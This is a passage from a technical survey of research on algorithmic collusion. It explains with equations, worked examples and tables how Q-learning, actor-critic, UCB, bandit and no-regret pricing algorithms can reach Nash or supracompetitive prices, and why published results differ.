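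The step size $\alpha_t$ shrinks over time, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is random noise that makes the program explore. If the critic is accurate, the quantity it rates highest is the best response to the rival's current rule. As the steps become small, the noise averages out and the two rules follow the path of a differential equation:

$$\dot\rho=B(\rho)-\rho$$

Here $\rho$ contains both firms' rules, and $B(\rho)$ contains each firm's best response to the other's rule. The rules stop changing when $B(\rho)=\rho$. Each rule is then a best response to the other, so every rest point is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

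Learners do not reach all of these equilibria. An equilibrium is stable if the learners' rules return to it after any small push, and unstable if some small pushes drive them further away. Possnig proves that learners converge to a given stable equilibrium with positive probability and to a given unstable one with probability zero, because exploration keeps pushing them off the unstable one. They may also cycle indefinitely.

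The proof requires the step sizes to shrink, but slowly enough that the rules can still change by any amount. Every state must keep recurring whatever the firms do. The most demanding condition is that the critic's estimates must get closer and closer to the true values even as the rival keeps changing. Possnig concedes that this assumption "sweeps away the issue of non-stationarity", which is much of what makes learning against another learner hard. The proof does not cover ordinary Q-learning.

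### Two states that each hold one bit

Possnig compares two kinds of state, each with only two values. One records whether last period's price was high or low. The other, which Possnig calls direction-switching, is either A or B. It switches after a low market price and stays the same after a high one.

The direction-switching state is equivalent to recording whether the number of low prices so far is odd or even. A program could not reconstruct it from any fixed number of recent prices, because it also depends on all the earlier ones. Adding more past prices to a state therefore does not necessarily add the information the program needs.

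Suppose both firms produce the Nash quantity in both states. This is an equilibrium whatever the state records, so it allows a direct comparison. Under standard assumptions about demand and cost, it is unstable if and only if

$$\left|BR'_N+\delta\,\frac{P'_{AB}+P'_{BA}}{1-\delta+\delta(P_{AB}+P_{BA})}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}}\right|>1$$

The first term, $BR'_N$, is the slope of the one-period best response. It is the change in a firm's best quantity when its rival produces one more unit, and lies between −1 and 0 in this model. The second term accounts for the future. $P_{AB}$ is the probability of moving from A to B, and $P'_{AB}$ is how that probability changes as output rises. $P_{BA}$ and $P'_{BA}$ are the same for moves from B to A. The fraction $u_2/u_{11}$ is the effect of the rival's output on the firm's profit, divided by the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output.

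The test is whether a small difference in output between the two states dies out or grows. Suppose the rival begins to produce slightly less in A and slightly more in B, which makes A the better state to be in. With a direction-switching state, a firm in A wants to avoid a low price, because that would end the good state, so it holds back its output. In B it wants a low price, because that would end the bad state, so it produces more, and its output now differs between the states in the same direction as the rival's. In Possnig's numerical example, the first term is −0.5 and the second is 2.28, for a sum of 1.78. Each firm therefore responds to a small difference between the states with one 1.78 times as large, and the firms move away from the Nash equilibrium.

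If the state is last period's price, a high price today leads to the same state tomorrow, whatever the current state is. A firm that prefers one of the states therefore shifts its output in the same direction in both, which does not widen the difference between the two outputs. In the formula, $P'_{AB}$ and $P'_{BA}$ cancel out and only the slope of −0.5 remains, so the difference halves and changes sign at each response. The Nash equilibrium is then stable and the firms can learn it.

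The direction-switching state can also support a collusive equilibrium, with output below the Nash quantity in A and above it in B. In A, a firm is tempted to produce more, but doing so raises the chance of a low price, which would move play to B. In B, it is tempted to produce less, but doing so raises the chance of a high price, which would extend the punishment by another period. This resembles a noisy form of win-stay-lose-shift, since each firm repeats its last quantity after a high price and changes it after a low one. A firm that remembered its own last quantity as well as the last price could follow the same rule.

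Possnig's (2024) revision of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* gives conditions under which the Nash equilibrium is unstable and a collusive equilibrium of this kind exists. Low prices must be better evidence of high output than high prices are. The chance of a price below the cutoff must respond most strongly to output around the Nash level and hardly at all at the extremes. Firms must also be patient enough. In the same markets, repeating the Nash quantity is the only symmetric equilibrium if the state is last period's price and the cutoff between high and low is the same in both states.

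The collusive equilibrium must also be stable for the firms to learn it. The instability of the Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, so the stability of the collusive equilibrium has to be checked for each market.

A second bit would not necessarily help. Possnig uses a result by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, which implies that if firms choose from a finite list of quantities, the best symmetric equilibrium in a market like this needs only one good and one bad state. A direction-switching state with suitable price cutoffs can implement this equilibrium. This fits Abreu's finding that a strategy has to record little.

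However, the designers choose this state before learning begins, and the analysis assumes that both firms use the same one and always agree on its current value. If one program were in A while the other was in B, one firm would restrict output while the other flooded the market. The theory does not show that a program with a long record of prices would construct such a state itself, or that two programs would construct the same one.

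### What happened in the simulations

In Possnig's 2023 example, the discount factor is 0.98 and the Nash quantity is 1.58. In the collusive equilibrium, each firm restrains output to 1.52 in the good state, about 4 percent below the Nash quantity, and punishes by producing 1.94 in the bad state, about 23 percent above it. A mirror-image equilibrium reverses the roles of states A and B.

Possnig ran 96 simulations of 25,000 steps for each set-up. When the firms started close to the Nash equilibrium and saw only last period's price, all runs stayed close to it. When they started in the same area but saw the direction-switching state, every run moved away, and most gathered around one of the two collusive equilibria. When the starting points were spread across much of the possible range, all runs went to the Nash equilibrium if the firms saw only last period's price, and to a collusive equilibrium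 if they saw the direction-switching state.

In *An online Appendix to: Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) repeated the exercise in a new example with 960 runs of a million periods each. With the direction-switching state, 99.8 percent of the runs from random starting points ended near the best collusive equilibrium, as did 98.1 percent of those starting near the Nash equilibrium, and none ended at the Nash equilibrium. When the state was last period's price, every run ended at the Nash equilibrium.

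At each step, the simulation gave the firms the exact value of every action against the rival's current rule, so they did not have to estimate these values from experience. Possnig describes it as a noisy version of the differential equation, not as a simulation of a feasible algorithm. The results therefore support the stability analysis and suggest that, in these two examples, firms move toward collusion from distant starting points as well as nearby ones. They do not show how many periods a program would need if it had to estimate the values from its own profits, and the theorems give no rate of convergence.

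### From quantities to a grid of prices

Possnig notes that the instability test also applies to games with smooth profits other than Cournot competition. In the standard pricing market from the first section, the slope of the best response at the Nash price is about 0.42, so the second term would have to exceed 0.58 or fall below −1.42 to make the Nash price unstable. A two-valued state might achieve this if its transitions reacted strongly enough to prices. But Possnig derives the collusive equilibrium and its stability for firms that choose quantities, and these results do not automatically extend to Bertrand competition.

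*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024), which Possnig co-wrote, proves a folk theorem for learners in games with finitely many actions, such as pricing games with a finite list of prices. The theorem covers ordinary Q-learning. The proof starts from the bounded-memory folk theorem for patient players in the previous section and adds one period of punishment to make its equilibria strict, so that every departure causes a definite loss. The learners keep to such an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired if their Q-tables start close enough to the equilibrium's values and the learning rate is small enough and falls with each visit to an entry.

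In the theorem about learning, the learners' preferred actions match the equilibrium from the beginning and never change. The theorem therefore shows that programs can keep a reward-punishment strategy once their tables almost contain it, but not that they will find one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues write that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" such equilibria, but they don't prove this. They leave open the size of the region around each equilibrium from which learners reach it, and how fast they get there.

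They prove a similar result for a family of methods, including gradient learning, that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. These learners must also start near the equilibrium. They converge to behaviour that matches it in every situation that arises, but their responses to departures that never happen may differ from the equilibrium responses. High prices could then persist even though the programs had not fully learned the punishments that are supposed to sustain them.

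The theorem also applies to low prices. If a one-period Nash equilibrium is strict, repeating it in every state is a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, so Q-learners that start near it will probably stay. Possnig finds that the right state can drive learners away from the Nash equilibrium, but in that model firms choose from a continuous range of quantities. Even a tiny change in the rival's rule then changes a firm's best response, so small differences can build up. With a list of 15 prices, a small enough change in the rival's rule leaves the best price the same, so Possnig's result does not carry over to the usual Q-learning simulations.

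In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) obtain another folk theorem for learners with enough memory and patience. It applies to potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own action.

### Does memory raise prices?

Price-setting Q-learners can reach high prices without punishment even when their state allows it. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, study firms that observe all of last period's prices, choose from a finite list, and eventually stop experimenting. Even if every entry in their Q-tables starts at zero, the firms have a positive probability of settling permanently on a given supracompetitive price.

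The proof considers a single path on which every firm happens to charge that price throughout the experimental phase. None tries undercutting, so none learns that it is profitable. The same argument works for the competitive price. Each further period of experimentation makes such a path less likely, so the proof guarantees only a very small probability of the outcome when firms experiment for long, though other paths may also lead to it. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that produce grim trigger, so firms that see the same state can charge high prices with or without a threat of punishment.

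Learners without any memory can also cooperate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace this to correlated errors in the two programs' estimates. Memory might raise prices further by adding deterrence to this mechanism, but their model cannot test this because they exclude strategies that depend on past play in order to isolate the errors.

Possnig's comparison suggests that the conjecture is too simple. Actor-critic learners with no state converge to the Nash equilibrium in the Cournot market. In the simulations, learners that saw last period's price also converged to it, and only those with the direction-switching state colluded. Memory made a difference there only when the firms could use it to tell whether they were supposed to be cooperating or punishing.

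## Learners with no memory of past prices

A threat of punishment cannot sustain high prices between two stateless learners. Once learning and exploration stop, a stateless learner charges the same price in every period, so a rival can undercut it forever without provoking a response. While it is still learning, however, the rival's past prices affect its estimates. It may react to a price cut because its profits have fallen, and a rival that knew how it learns could take this reaction into account.

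Punishment also can't deter a program that gives too little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of zero, the program maximizes only the current period's profit, so no threat of later punishment could keep it from undercutting, even if its state recorded every past price.

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) let Q-learning firms choose quantities. The firms generally learned to produce less than the Nash quantity, which raises the market price, though they rarely reached full collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than firms that could remember and plan ahead. If the threat of punishment had been holding output down, the firms without memory should have produced more.

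### Learning only from the price charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, trace high prices to how much a program learns from each period. In their model, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10. The firms choose among 100 prices and have a discount factor of zero. The Nash price is just above 2 and the monopoly price is 10.

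A program that updates asynchronously, as in ordinary Q-learning, revises only its estimate for the price it charged. A program that updates synchronously also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises all its estimates. In 100 simulated runs, synchronous programs quickly converged to the Nash price, while asynchronous programs settled well above cost.

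The asynchronous programs' entries started at very high values. Every price they tried earned less than its entry predicted, so they moved on to another without any random exploration. Suppose both programs charge 9 in the same period, share the market and earn 3.5 each. Either could earn 6.9 by charging 8.90, but its entry for 8.90 reflects earlier periods in which the rival often charged less and the program sold nothing. If all other entries have fallen below 3.5, both programs charge 9 forever. A synchronous program would immediately calculate that charging 8.90 earns 6.9, and would undercut.

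Asker and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, programs that maximise current profit reach Nash prices if they update synchronously, even if they can respond to past prices. They also added random exploration to the asynchronous programs for twice as long as the original programs took to settle, but this lowered prices only to a limited extent.

Building in the knowledge that demand falls as the price rises was much more effective. A firm that sells nothing at 9 can then infer that it would also sell nothing at 9.50. If it sells half a unit at 9, it can infer that it would sell at least half a unit at 8.90, earning at least 3.45. More competition also helped. With five firms, even asynchronous programs showed little tendency to settle above the competitive price.

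### How two programs' errors line up

Programs that explore at random can also reach high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza study stateless Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma and experiment with a small, constant probability. The table illustrates their mechanism with the profits from the two-price game in the second section. The starting estimates are invented, and the learning rate is 0.15. The programs give no weight to future profits and happen not to experiment during these six periods. Each pair of estimates lists the value of the high price first.

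| Period | A's price | B's price | A's estimates afterwards | B's estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.338, 0.340 | 0.338, 0.330 |
| 1 | Low | High | 0.338, 0.344 | 0.305, 0.330 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.338, 0.326 | 0.305, 0.314 |
| 3 | High | Low | 0.305, 0.326 | 0.305, 0.322 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0.305, 0.311 | 0.305, 0.307 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.305, 0.297 | 0.305, 0.295 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.310, 0.297 | 0.310, 0.295 |

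At the start, A's past experiments have left its estimate for the low price slightly above its estimate for the high price, so A undercuts B. B earns little at the high price and switches to the low one. When both charge the low price, they earn only 0.2229 each, and their estimates for it fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither program is charging it. After period 5, both programs have a higher estimate for the high price, and they return to it at the same time.

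Each program ends up comparing what it earns when both charge the high price with what it earns when both charge the low one, and it underrates charging the low price alone. Later experiments correct this, and another round of low prices follows. Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling, and find that it produces cycles in which the programs cooperate most of the time. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), their proof covers moderate exploration rates that are the same for both programs.

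The mechanism depends on unequal learning speeds. A program updates its estimate for its preferred price in almost every period but updates the other estimate only when it experiments, so an error in the other estimate can last a long time. Banchio and Mantegazza show that coupling disappears if the program updates all its estimates at the same speed. The program then learns to play only undominated strategies, which in this game means charging the low price.

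In the six periods in the table, one firm undercuts, a short price war follows, and both firms return to the high price. This pattern resembles a reward-punishment strategy, but neither program can detect that the other has deviated.

### Lambin's explanation of high prices and price wars

Lambin argues in *Less than meets the eye* that something similar happened in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, where the programs had one period of memory. Each program first estimates what its prices earn while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates can differ greatly from what the same prices earn once both programs stop experimenting. Learning inertia keeps the wrong estimates in place, because a program rarely retries prices that look bad. As both programs experiment less, each can fail to discover that undercutting its rival would be profitable.

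A calculation for the standard market shows how this can work without any memory. Suppose two identical programs first learn what each of the 15 prices earns against a rival that picks prices at random. The best is 1.58, which earns 0.314 on average. Both programs then stop experimenting and charge 1.58, but each now earns only 0.266 because the rival no longer charges higher prices by chance. Each program lowers its estimate of what 1.58 earns until another price has a higher estimate, and then switches to that price. The programs abandon 1.51, 1.54, 1.62 and 1.66 for the same reason.

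The programs stop at 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, with a profit gain of about 0.71. This price earned 0.301 against a random rival, but each program earns 0.304 when both charge it, so the entry for 1.70 rises. Either program could earn 0.321 by returning to 1.58 alone, but its entry for 1.58 reflects profits from periods when both charged that price.

This outcome can easily be undone. At a learning rate of 0.15, if a program tried 1.58 about three times while its rival stayed at 1.70, 1.58 would look better again. The result therefore depends on how often each program experiments after its rival has mostly stopped experimenting. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that imperfect exploration could produce outcomes that merely look collusive.

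Lambin traces the apparent price wars to the same two causes, simultaneous experiments and inertia. In a program with memory, the entries for rarely visited states may still reflect the time when both programs were experimenting. When a forced price cut takes the programs into one of these states, the price that looks best could be one that did well against a rival pricing at random, such as 1.58. The programs might then pass through several more rarely visited states before they return to their usual price. If so, these two causes would produce both the high price and the price war, and the threat of a price war would not be keeping the price high.

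As evidence, Lambin reports that a memoryless version of the standard simulation also produces supracompetitive prices. The theory covers both the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe and programs that settle on constant prices, as they did in 64 percent of the original simulations. *On algorithmic collusion and reward punishment schemes* (Lambin and Epivent, 2024) found that price rises, too, trigger price wars, which also fits the theory.

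If high prices are mistakes, a better algorithm should be able to profit from them. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov use simulations to show that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They suggest that technical progress may reduce apparent collusion in some situations.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, respond to an earlier version of the work by Asker and colleagues. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme makes the high prices an equilibrium, and spurious if the programs have failed to find a more profitable price. They agree that the memoryless programs' high prices were spurious, but attribute them to the optimistic starting values rather than to asynchronous updating.

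To test this, they simulated two stateless Q-learners that sell identical products at a unit cost of 1 to customers who will pay up to 2. With thorough random exploration (about 170 random trials of each price), almost all of the 1,000 simulations settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and none ended more than one step higher. With optimistic starting values and no random exploration, prices stayed well above cost.

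With one period of memory, programs that explored at random priced competitively at low discount factors and charged more as the discount factor rose, as one would expect from genuine collusion. Programs with optimistic starting values charged high prices even at a discount factor close to zero, where the threat of punishment could not have sustained them. Their high prices therefore came from the starting values rather than from punishment.

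Calvano and colleagues had run similar controls in the standard market in 2020. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the 12 percent that the price grid alone can produce. With one period of memory, the gain fell from over 80 percent at a discount factor of 0.95 to 16 percent at 0.35. They conclude that their programs price almost competitively when no other equilibrium exists, and that the programs must therefore have learned more sophisticated strategies when they charge more.

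These controls are evidence against the view that Q-learning always produces high prices by mistake. But both comparisons change more than the ability to punish. Removing the memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. With the same exploration schedule, the program updates each entry far more often, so it is more likely to correct its errors.

The discount factor also affects learning. According to Calvano and colleagues, the weight of new profits relative to old information is roughly $\alpha(1-\delta)$. With a learning rate of 0.15, this weight rises from 0.0075 to 0.0975 as the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.35. They suggest that faster updating may explain why the profit gain rises slightly at still lower discount factors, although in theory it should fall further.

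Collusion is also possible at a discount factor of 0.35. Grim trigger cannot sustain the monopoly price at that level, because doing so requires a discount factor of about 0.39. But it can sustain a price of 1.85, which requires only about 0.31 and would give a profit gain of about 0.96. The programs therefore priced almost competitively although a much more profitable equilibrium existed. Only a discount factor of zero removes every possible reward and punishment.

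### Correlated price experiments

Many real sellers may ignore their rivals' prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of the Amazon sellers in one sample ran pricing algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. They study firms that use an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which treats the market as if no rival existed. In its basic form, the algorithm gives price $k$ the index

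$$I_{k,t}=\bar\pi_{k,t}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_{k,t}}}$$

and charges the price with the highest index. Here $\bar\pi_{k,t}$ is the average profit from that price so far and $n_{k,t}$ the number of times the firm has charged it. The second term favours prices that the firm has rarely tried, so UCB explores without choosing prices at random.

In the main simulations, each firm has zero costs and sells $0.48-0.9p+0.6p'$ units at price $p$ if its rival charges $p'$. The Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Each firm observes its profit with random noise. After two million periods, prices were close to the Nash price when the noise was large and close to the monopoly price when the noise was small.

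With little noise, two identical UCB programs receive almost the same profits and therefore tend to try the same prices at the same time. The two final prices were within one cent of each other in 3 percent of simulations in the noisiest markets and 69 percent in the least noisy. If the firms always move together, each observes the profit curve $p(0.48-0.3p)$, which peaks at a price of 0.80. Demand seems much less sensitive to price than it is, because a firm never observes what happens when it cuts its price alone.

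Two further simulations support this explanation, and their results held at every noise level. When both firms explored at random in 1 percent of periods and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit, they reached the Nash price. When one firm used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, both reached the monopoly price.

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, analyse the cases in between. Their sellers vary their prices slightly around a current price, estimate a linear demand curve, and move towards the price that looks most profitable. If a seller cannot see its rivals' prices, and the rivals' price experiments are correlated with its own, it attributes part of the effect of their price changes on demand to its own price.

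Applied to the demand function above, with equally large experiments whose correlation is $\rho$, each firm estimates a slope of $-0.9+0.6\rho$. Both firms then settle at

$$p=\frac{0.48}{1.2-0.6\rho}$$

This gives 0.40 if the experiments are independent, 0.53 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.80 if they are perfectly correlated. Sellers do not need to coordinate their experiments on purpose. Light and Wang suggest that limits on how often sellers can query a platform, or shared repricing software, could lead many sellers to change prices at the same time. If sellers observe all rivals' prices and include them in the estimate, the bias disappears and prices converge to the Nash price.

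In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) call a seller oblivious if it leaves rivals' prices out of its demand estimate. They find that even when such sellers experiment independently, prices may not converge to the Nash price if the experiments fade too quickly. In one example, the Nash price is 1.56 and the collusive price is about 2.08. Of three simulations with the same settings, one ended near the Nash price, one near the collusive price, and one near neither. If the sellers keep experimenting, prices converge to the Nash price, but the experiments permanently reduce the sellers' revenue.

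In their model, sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand estimates earn more than oblivious sellers in the same market. If all sellers can choose whether to include rivals' prices, the only strict pure-strategy equilibrium is for all of them to do so, and the market then converges to the Nash price. Observing rivals' prices therefore makes this market more competitive, because sellers use the information to estimate demand instead of to punish rivals.

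### Bandit algorithms that reach the Nash price

Bichler and colleagues prove that a large class of bandit algorithms converges to competitive prices. An algorithm is mean-based if it almost never charges a price whose average profit is clearly below another's. The average covers all past periods, including those in which the firm charged something else. Formally, let $\bar u_t(a)$ be the average profit that price $a$ would have earned before period $t$. Whenever

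$$\bar u_t(a')-\bar u_t(a)>\gamma_t$$

for some other price $a'$, the algorithm charges $a$ with probability at most $\gamma_t$, and $\gamma_t$ shrinks to zero.

A firm that observes only its own profit can estimate these averages. The Exp3 algorithm, for example, divides each observed profit by the probability that it would choose that price. This gives more weight to each trial of a rarely chosen price, to correct for how seldom the algorithm tries it.

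The proof relies on repeated elimination. Some prices are never a best response, whatever the rival does, so they come to earn less on average than other prices and the firms stop charging them. Once those prices are gone, others stop being best responses and are eliminated in turn. In the standard market with a continuous range of prices, a firm whose rival never charges more than 1.97 has no reason to charge more than about 1.68. If neither firm exceeds 1.68, neither has a reason to exceed 1.56. The limit then falls to 1.51, 1.49 and eventually the Nash price of 1.47. A similar process eliminates prices that are too low.

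When firms choose from a finite list of prices, they end up at the Nash price or very close to it under all three types of demand that Bichler and colleagues consider. The theorem holds even when profits are noisy and firms enter at different times, but it does not establish how long convergence takes.

Their experiments cover algorithms outside the theorem, in five two-firm markets with 250,000 periods per run. Pairs of identical programs ended near the Nash price if they explored at random in a fixed share of periods, used a practical variant of Exp3, or used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible profit for each price and chooses the price with the highest draw. Only pairs of UCB programs kept prices high, and their results varied widely between runs. When two different algorithms competed, prices ended close to the Nash level, and were only slightly above it when UCB faced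 random exploration. UCB programs also kept prices high much less often when there were more than three sellers.

### A learner against a fixed price distribution

Competition between different algorithms does not always drive prices down, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a market in which one firm uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more the firm would have earned by charging the best single price in every period. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per period shrinks to zero. The other firm draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever has happened before.

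Suppose that production is free, customers buy one unit from the cheaper firm, and the monopoly price is 1. The second firm chooses prices between $1/e\approx0.37$ and 1 so that

$$\Pr(\text{price}\ge p)=\frac{1}{e\,p}$$

This means that it charges exactly 1 with probability $1/e$. If the learner charges any $p$ in this range, it earns about $p\times1/(ep)=1/e$. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the most profitable, and the learner moves there. It then sells only when its rival charges 1. The rival makes the sale in all other periods and earns

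$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac1e$$

Customers pay $2/e$ on average, about 74 percent of the monopoly price, and each firm earns about 0.37, compared with almost nothing under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence for the same figure. They also prove that such a pair of algorithms can be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which firms choose algorithms, if the learner satisfies a stricter no-regret condition.

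They conclude that high prices require neither a threat nor a failure to optimise. Neither algorithm's code contains an explicit threat, but the learner's reaction to a sustained price cut restrains its rival much as a punishment would. The rival could earn almost 1 in any single period by charging slightly less than the learner, but if it did this all the time, the learner would stop making sales and lower its own price.

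Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that this outcome is non-competitive but not collusive. Collusion requires choices by both firms, and here only the firm with the fixed distribution behaves non-competitively. The learner does what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand is stable.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that would catch that firm. The audit measures calibrated regret by checking, for each price the firm charged, whether another price would have earned more in those periods. In the example above, the firm would fail because of the periods when it charged 0.37 while the learner charged nearly 1. If two firms both have vanishing calibrated regret, prices cannot stay above the competitive level. A test of ordinary regret is too weak, because both firms can pass it at supracompetitive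 prices. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices do become competitive in this simple market if both firms use mean-based no-regret algorithms.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Algorithm | Exploration | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker and colleagues | Q-learning that updates only the price charged | Optimistic starting values | Well above Nash |
| Asker and colleagues | Q-learning that updates all prices | None needed | Nash |
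| Calvano and colleagues (2021) | Stateless Q-learning, identical products | Random, fading | About 1.07 at a cost of 1 |
| Calvano and colleagues (2020) | Stateless Q-learning, standard market | Random, fading | Slightly above Nash |
| Lambin | Stateless Q-learning, standard market | Simultaneous, fading | Above Nash |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Stateless Q-learning, two actions | Random, constant rate | Cycles, mostly high |
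| Hansen and colleagues | UCB against UCB | Not random | Near monopoly with little noise, Nash with much noise |
| Hansen and colleagues | Best average profit so far | Random, 1 percent of periods | Nash |
| Bichler and colleagues | Mean-based algorithms | Depends on the algorithm | Nash or very close |
| Light and Wang | Demand estimates without rivals' prices | Positively correlated | Above Nash |
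| Wu and Zeevi | Demand estimates without rivals' prices | Independent, fading or persistent | Varies by run if fading, Nash if persistent |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | No-regret learner against fixed distribution | Depends on the learner | Up to about 74 percent of monopoly or more |

Most of these differences depend on whether a firm learns what it would earn if it alone cut its price. Synchronous programs calculate this profit, and programs that experiment randomly and independently observe it if they experiment enough. Two UCB programs that change their prices together never observe it. The fixed-distribution case is an exception, because the learner there does respond optimally to its rival's prices.

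Random exploration led to cycles of high prices for Banchio and Mantegazza but to the Nash price for Hansen and colleagues, probably because their programs average profits differently. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learner gives each new observation the same weight, so its estimates for rarely tried prices change slowly. The program of Hansen and colleagues uses a plain average, in which the tenth trial of a price counts for a tenth of the estimate. Each new trial therefore changes the estimate more when a price has had few trials, which roughly equalises the learning speeds. The markets also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation.

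Asker and colleagues found exploration much less effective than Calvano and colleagues did, but they added it to programs with optimistic starting values, whereas Calvano and colleagues used neutral ones. Calvano and colleagues note that more exploration also brought the optimistic programs closer to equilibrium.

Lambin's memoryless replication is harder to reconcile with the 2020 control, because both use the standard market. Lambin's theory suggests that the amount and timing of exploration could account for the difference. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found no collusion between Q-learners that explored enough. Without a comparison at identical settings, it is unclear whether exploration also explains the conflict in the standard market.

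Even if memoryless programs price competitively after thorough exploration, programs with memory may charge more because they have far more entries to learn and so make more mistakes, rather than because they punish. Asker and colleagues reduced this problem by using synchronous updating in programs that remember last period's prices and value future profits. These programs still charged more than the Nash price, though much less than asynchronous ones. Part of the gap above the Nash price came from incentives like those of a trigger strategy, but a comparison with programs that could not respond to past prices showed that a significant part did not come from punishment.

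## The two-price game, where every strategy can be listed

If each firm can charge only two prices, researchers can compare the strategies that programs learn with a complete list of the possible ones. With one period of memory there are four states, one for each combination of last period's prices, and a strategy assigns the high or the low price to each state. Each firm therefore has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Den Boer and colleagues checked every pair in the two-price market from the second section.

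They found only three equilibria. In each one, both firms use the same strategy: grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, or always-defect, which means charging the low price in every state. Under grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, a firm responds to an undercut by charging the low price, so only these two are reward-punishment equilibria.

### Exploration delays the collusive equilibria

den Boer and colleagues also worked out which strategies are equilibria while the programs are still exploring. In their definition, each firm faces a rival that follows its strategy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the two prices at random. Always-defect is an equilibrium at every level of exploration, but the two collusive equilibria exist only if exploration is low enough.

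To see why, suppose that both firms follow win-stay-lose-shift and both charged the high price last period. Charging the low price this period raises a firm's profit by 0.0304 if its rival charges the high price and by 0.1049 if its rival charges the low one. The rival charges the low price with probability $\varepsilon/2$, so the average gain is about $0.0304+0.037\varepsilon$.

Exploration also weakens the punishment. When the rival picks a price at random, the two prices are equally likely to match or differ whatever the firm charges, so undercutting affects the next state only with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The punishment is milder too, because the rival sometimes charges the low price when it should cooperate and the high price when it should punish. This reduces the loss from 0.1146 to about $0.1146-0.182\varepsilon$. Undercutting does not pay if

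$$0.0304+0.037\,\varepsilon\le\delta\,(1-\varepsilon)\,(0.1146-0.182\,\varepsilon)$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, this holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.292. Grim trigger punishes for longer, so it tolerates more exploration, up to 0.515.

A related theorem by den Boer and colleagues covers any number of prices. For every discount factor, there is a level of exploration above which the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge one fixed price in every state. If a rival always prices at random, nothing a firm does now affects the rival's later prices, so in every state the firm should charge whatever earns the most on average against a random price. That price beats the others by a definite margin, so it remains the best choice if the rival explores slightly less. With the usual 15 prices it is 1.58, which is above the Nash price although no threat supports it. The theorem does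 not show how far exploration has to fall with 15 prices before punishment strategies can become equilibria.

### When the programs learned to punish

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two separate Q-learners in the two-price game, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. They made exploration fall as $\varepsilon_t=e^{-0.0001t}$, much faster than in the 15-price simulations, because the table has only eight entries. Under this schedule, the limits of 0.515 and 0.292 each correspond to a specific period in the simulation.

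| Strategy of both firms | Equilibrium from period | Share of runs that ended there |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 3.6% |
| Grim trigger | 6,633 | 2.4% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 12,308 | 41% |
| Any other pair | Never | About 53% |

Before period 12,308, almost no pair of programs used win-stay-lose-shift. Its share then rose until about period 40,000.

The slow rise has to do with how rarely the programs visit the state they need to learn about. Most pairs were charging the low price in every state when win-stay-lose-shift became an equilibrium. To adopt it, both programs have to learn that the high price is worth charging after a period in which both charged it. They reach that state only if both explore at once and both pick the high price, which has a probability of $\varepsilon^2/4$. That probability is about 1 in 47 at period 12,308, but only 1 in 12,000 at period 40,000.

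A single visit is rarely enough. In that state, the programs' estimates for the high price rise relative to those for the low price if both firms charge the high price again, which at first requires another joint experiment. The same happens if both charge the low price, because their estimates for the low price then fall. If only one firm charges the high price, it earns just 0.1180 and lowers its estimate for that price, while its rival earns 0.3679 and raises its estimate for the low price. The two programs also have to switch at about the same time, since a program that switches alone keeps earning 0.1180 until it switches back. Repeated joint experiments become less likely as exploration fades, so a pair that misses them early will probably never reach win-stay-lose-shift.

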